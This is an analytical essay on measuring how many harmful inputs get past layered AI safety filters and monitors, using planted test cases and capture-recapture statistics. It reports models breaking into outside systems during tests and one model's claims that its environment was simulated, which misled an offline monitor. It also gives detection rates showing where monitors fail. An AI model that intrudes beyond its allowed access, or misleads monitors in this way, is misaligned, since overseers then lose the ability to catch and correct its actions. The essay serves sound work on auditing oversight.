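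*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. The increase in the evidence they needed was larger when they learned after every search whether they had been right, perhaps because they were mostly told that there had been nothing to find. The paper also cites experiments in which rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

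Planted cases make targets less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter among similar shapes and added extra searches that always contained a target. This improved detection of the rare targets in the ordinary searches, from 68% to 76% in one experiment. But when students had to look for two different letters and the researchers planted only one, detection of the other did not improve. Another remedy is to have two people read each scan. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over this approach.

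This problem mainly affects human reviewers, because a classifier with a fixed threshold gives an input the same score however rare harm is. Planted cases could keep reviewers alert while they read conversations that neither layer flagged, and could also measure their recall. But if all the planted cases involve fraud, reviewers could miss many requests about weapons without lowering their measured recall.

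### Planting before or after the filter

The result also depends on where the operator inserts the test cases. Suppose they have the same mix of wording and difficulty as the 1,000 harmful inputs in the running example.

| 100 planted cases | Filter blocks | Monitor flags | Neither catches | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent through the filter | 90 | 4 | 6 | System miss rate, 6% |
| Sent straight to the monitor | Not used | 89 or 90 | 10 or 11 | Stand-alone recall, 89.5% |
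| Sent straight to the monitor, using only cases that the filter misses | Not used | 40 | 60 | Conditional recall, 40% |

Planting test cases before the filter tests the whole stack, but only ten of the 100 cases reach the monitor, too few to show much about how well it works. The operator would need to plant about 1,000 cases for 100 to get past the filter. The estimate of the system's miss rate is also imprecise, since six misses in 100 cases give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13%.

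Airports use threat image projection to test only how screeners read X-ray scans, and covert tests that can also cover bag searches and pat-downs. IFSEC Global describes an investigation in which undercover officers got mock weapons and explosives through US airport checkpoints more than 70% of the time. A similar investigation two years earlier had found a failure rate of 95%. These rates are for whole checkpoints, so they do not show whether the X-ray screeners or someone else failed. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the software reports it planted nothing.

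Planting test requests before the filter can reveal a layer that has stopped working. A few a day would probably have exposed the eleven-month gap on Anthropic's human feedback platforms within a day or two, but only if someone had thought to test those platforms.

Planted requests need realistic accounts as well as realistic text. A monitor that uses account history might rate a new test account as more suspicious, and an automatic ban after the first flag would stop the rest of the test. The operator would need many accounts that look ordinary, and would have to exclude their requests from its counts of real misuse.

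### Do planted cases resemble real ones?

In the earlier table that sorted harmful inputs by wording, the filter and monitor together missed one of 913 blunt inputs and 59 of 87 disguised ones. If an operator planted only blunt requests, it would measure a system miss rate of about 0.1%. With equal numbers of blunt and disguised requests, it would measure 34%. The true rate is 6%. The operator could correct its estimate by reweighting the two results, but only if it knew how much real harmful traffic was disguised. The inputs it detected would understate that share, because most of the inputs that got past both layers were disguised.

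Recent tests of AI monitoring software have the same weakness. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording what AI agents do, tested whether its software would remove passwords and similar credentials from the records. The software removed all 14 planted credentials. Even if these had been a random sample, the true miss rate could be as high as 19%. They were not random, because the developers had designed them to match the software's rules. The test shows that the rules work as written, but not whether they cover the credentials real agents handle.

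The timing of a planted case can also make it unrealistically easy to detect. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested a detector for unauthorised AI agents on company computers by running synthetic agents. Nearly all of them continuously displayed both signals the detector looks for, and the scans ran seconds after the agents started. Real agents work intermittently, so a periodic scan could easily miss them.

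*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) shows why a test also needs clean cases. The researchers generated 120 sets of financial audit documents, planted one error in each of 100 sets and left the other 20 clean. They then compared how often their monitors raised alarms as AI agents worked on the two groups. The alarm rates were statistically indistinguishable. If the researchers had counted alarms only on the sets with errors, they might have credited the monitors with finding those errors when the alarms had other causes.

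### Estimating missed cases from two detectors

Ecologists estimate the size of a population they can't fully observe by catching some of the animals twice. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 100 fish and find that 20 are marked. If marked fish are as easy to catch as unmarked ones, about 20% of the fish in the lake are marked, so the lake holds about 500 fish.

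This is the *Lincoln–Petersen* method. To apply it to two layers, let *N* be the unknown number of harmful inputs. The filter catches *n*₁ of them, the monitor catches *n*₂, and *m* is the number that both catch. If the layers work independently, the filter should catch the same share of the monitor's cases as of all cases:

*m* / *n*₂ ≈ *n*₁ / *N*, so *N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The operator needs the monitor's verdicts on blocked inputs, which an isolated re-run can supply, and reviewers have to remove false alarms from both layers' catches. In the running example, that gives:

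| Harmful inputs | Monitor flags | Monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 855 | 45 |
| Filter passes | 40 | Unknown (in truth, 60) |

The estimated total is 900 × 895 / 855, or about 942. The two layers caught 940 different inputs, so the estimate implies that only about two got past both. The true number is 60, so the operator would report a system miss rate of 0.2% instead of 6%.

The error comes from cases that are hard for both layers. They produce the positive covariance described earlier, which makes *m* larger than it would be if the layers' detections were independent. Because the formula divides by *m*, the estimated total is too small.

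The estimate can also be too high. In the reverse version of the running example, the monitor catches 450 of the 900 blocked harmful inputs and 80 of the 100 that pass. The formula gives a total of 900 × 530 / 450, or 1,060 harmful inputs, which implies that the filter and monitor both missed 80 when the true number is 20.

A small overlap error matters so much because the missing number is proportional to an odds ratio that nobody can observe:

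inputs missed by both = odds ratio × (45 × 40 / 855)

The odds ratio is the monitor's odds of flagging a blocked harmful input divided by its odds of flagging one that passed. Lincoln–Petersen assumes a ratio of 1, which gives an estimate of 2.1 missed inputs. The ratio here is 28.5, which gives 60. An operator who allowed for a ratio of up to 10 would conclude that the layers missed at most 21.

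Grouping similar inputs can help. Suppose that, of the 855 blocked inputs that the monitor caught, 852 were blunt requests and three were disguised ones.

| Harmful inputs | Filter blocks | Monitor flags | Both | Estimated total | Estimated missed by both | True number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 888 | 876 | 852 | 913 | 1 | 1 |
| Disguised | 12 | 19 | 3 | 76 | 48 | 59 |

The estimate of 49 missed inputs is far better than the estimate of two, but it depends on the three disguised requests that both layers caught. If the monitor had missed one of them, the estimate for disguised requests would have risen from 48 to 80. Grouping also requires the operator to know which features make an input hard for both layers.

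### When the first layer removes what it catches

In normal operation the monitor never receives the blocked inputs, so there is no overlap to count. Ecologists have a method for this situation too, called *removal sampling*. They catch and remove fish from a stretch of stream, then fish the same stretch again. If the second catch is much smaller than the first, few fish are probably left.

Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the two catches, and suppose each pass catches the same share *p* of the animals still there. Then *c*₁ = *pN* and *c*₂ = *p*(1 − *p*)*N*. Dividing the second by the first gives *c*₂/*c*₁ = 1 − *p*, and therefore:

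*N* = *c*₁ / *p* = *c*₁² / (*c*₁ − *c*₂)

In the running example, the filter catches 900 harmful inputs and the monitor catches 40 of those that remain. The formula gives 900² / (900 − 40), which is again about 942.

Both methods overestimate the share of harmful inputs that the monitor catches after the filter, so their agreement could mislead an operator. The true share is 40%. Lincoln–Petersen assumes it is 95%, the monitor's catch rate on the harmful inputs that the filter blocked. Removal sampling assumes that the filter and the monitor catch the same share of the harmful inputs that reach them, which works out at 95.6%. Under both methods, the 40 inputs the monitor caught appear to be nearly all the harmful inputs that passed the filter.

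Removal sampling requires only confirmed catches, with no re-run. However, its assumption fits two passes with the same net better than it fits two different classifiers, the second of which receives only what the first missed. A third layer, such as offline review, can expose the problem. If offline review found ten more harmful inputs, the operator would know that the estimate was too low, because it implied that only two remained.

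### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao developed an estimate that allows some cases to be harder to catch than others. It gives a minimum for the number of missed cases. The idea is that if many cases turned up only once in several searches, there are probably others that never turned up at all. For *t* searches, with *f*₁ cases found exactly once and *f*₂ found exactly twice:

cases never found ≥ ((*t* − 1) / *t*) × *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂)

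The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and applies to expected counts. It assumes that, for any given case, the searches are independent and equally likely to find it, though that likelihood can differ between cases.

Treated as two searches, the filter and monitor caught 855 harmful inputs in common, and another 85 were caught by only one of them. The formula for the minimum number missed by both gives 85² / (4 × 855), or about two. The layers actually missed 60, so the minimum is correct but provides no reassurance. In the reverse example, the formula gives a minimum of 156, although the layers missed only 20. It fails because it assumes that both layers have the same chance of catching any given input, while these two are good at catching different inputs.

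Repeated runs of one monitor fit the assumptions better. Some monitors give different verdicts on the same text, as gpt-oss-safeguard sometimes did in Karne's tests. Suppose an operator runs such a monitor five times over its stored traffic, and it catches 30 harmful inputs in exactly one run and 15 in exactly two. All five runs probably missed at least 0.8 × 30² / (2 × 15), or 24, harmful inputs. The number could be much higher, because the estimate doesn't include inputs that the monitor has no chance of catching.

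### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cybersecurity tests in which its models had broken into outside systems, and found three incidents. In its later alignment assessment, Anthropic explains that it had relied on an AI agent to find transcripts of tests with possible internet access, and that the agent had overlooked a set of them. In August 2026, while assembling material for METR, staff noticed the omission and found a fourth incident, from January, in the overlooked set. Reading the 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have found this incident, because its transcript was not among them.

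Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage kept the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* doubts that many other developers could search on this scale.

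The four known incidents served as accidental planted cases, and the search caught all of them. But with only four cases, the 95% upper bound on the search's miss rate is 53%. A search that finds only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

The search found no new incidents, which adds some evidence that few were missed. If the search had the same independent chance *r* of finding each incident, the probability of finding the four known ones and missing *k* others would be *r*⁴ × (1 − *r*)ᵏ. Even with the value of *r* that makes this result most likely, the probability is 8% for one missed incident and 2% for two. The search is therefore unlikely to have missed several incidents like the known ones. The evidence is somewhat weaker than these figures suggest, because Anthropic knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search.

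The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 4 × 4 / 4, or four incidents in total, which implies that none are hidden. But the estimate would be the same if there were ten more that neither search could detect. Claude models did much of the work in both searches, so the searches could easily share weaknesses.

Anthropic's tests of its monitors on three of the incidents show how this could happen. The auto-mode classifier in Claude Code checks each action before the agent takes it, while the offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards. The percentages are shares of the model's actions.

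| Monitor | Mythos 5 incident | Internal research model incident | Opus 4.7 incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-mode classifier | 66% blocked | 7% blocked | 55% blocked |
| Offline monitor | About 1% flagged | Incident caught | About 50% flagged |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | About 50% flagged | Nothing flagged | Not reported |

Mythos 5's claims that its environment was simulated misled the offline monitor. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor fixed this, but the monitor then missed the research model's incident, which it had caught only because that model's reasoning included an admission that it had caused harm. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents.

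The research model stopped its attack after realising the systems were real. When Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued. Those runs would probably have been harder for the monitor to catch, because the model might never have written that it was doing harm. The known incidents may therefore be easier to find than any not yet found. The large search was separate from this monitor, but it also relied on Claude to judge from a transcript what had happened.

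Planted transcripts would be more informative than a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage cleared. Even if reviewers read 300,000 of the cleared transcripts and found no incidents, there could still be about 4,700 in the rest. Anthropic already edits and re-runs its incident transcripts to study the models, so it could make 300 varied versions, including some in which the model never admits harm, and put them through both stages. If the search found all 300, its miss rate on incidents like these would be below about 1%. Some of the planted transcripts should contain no web address or public IP address, since the first stage might clear a real incident of that kind before Claude could review it.
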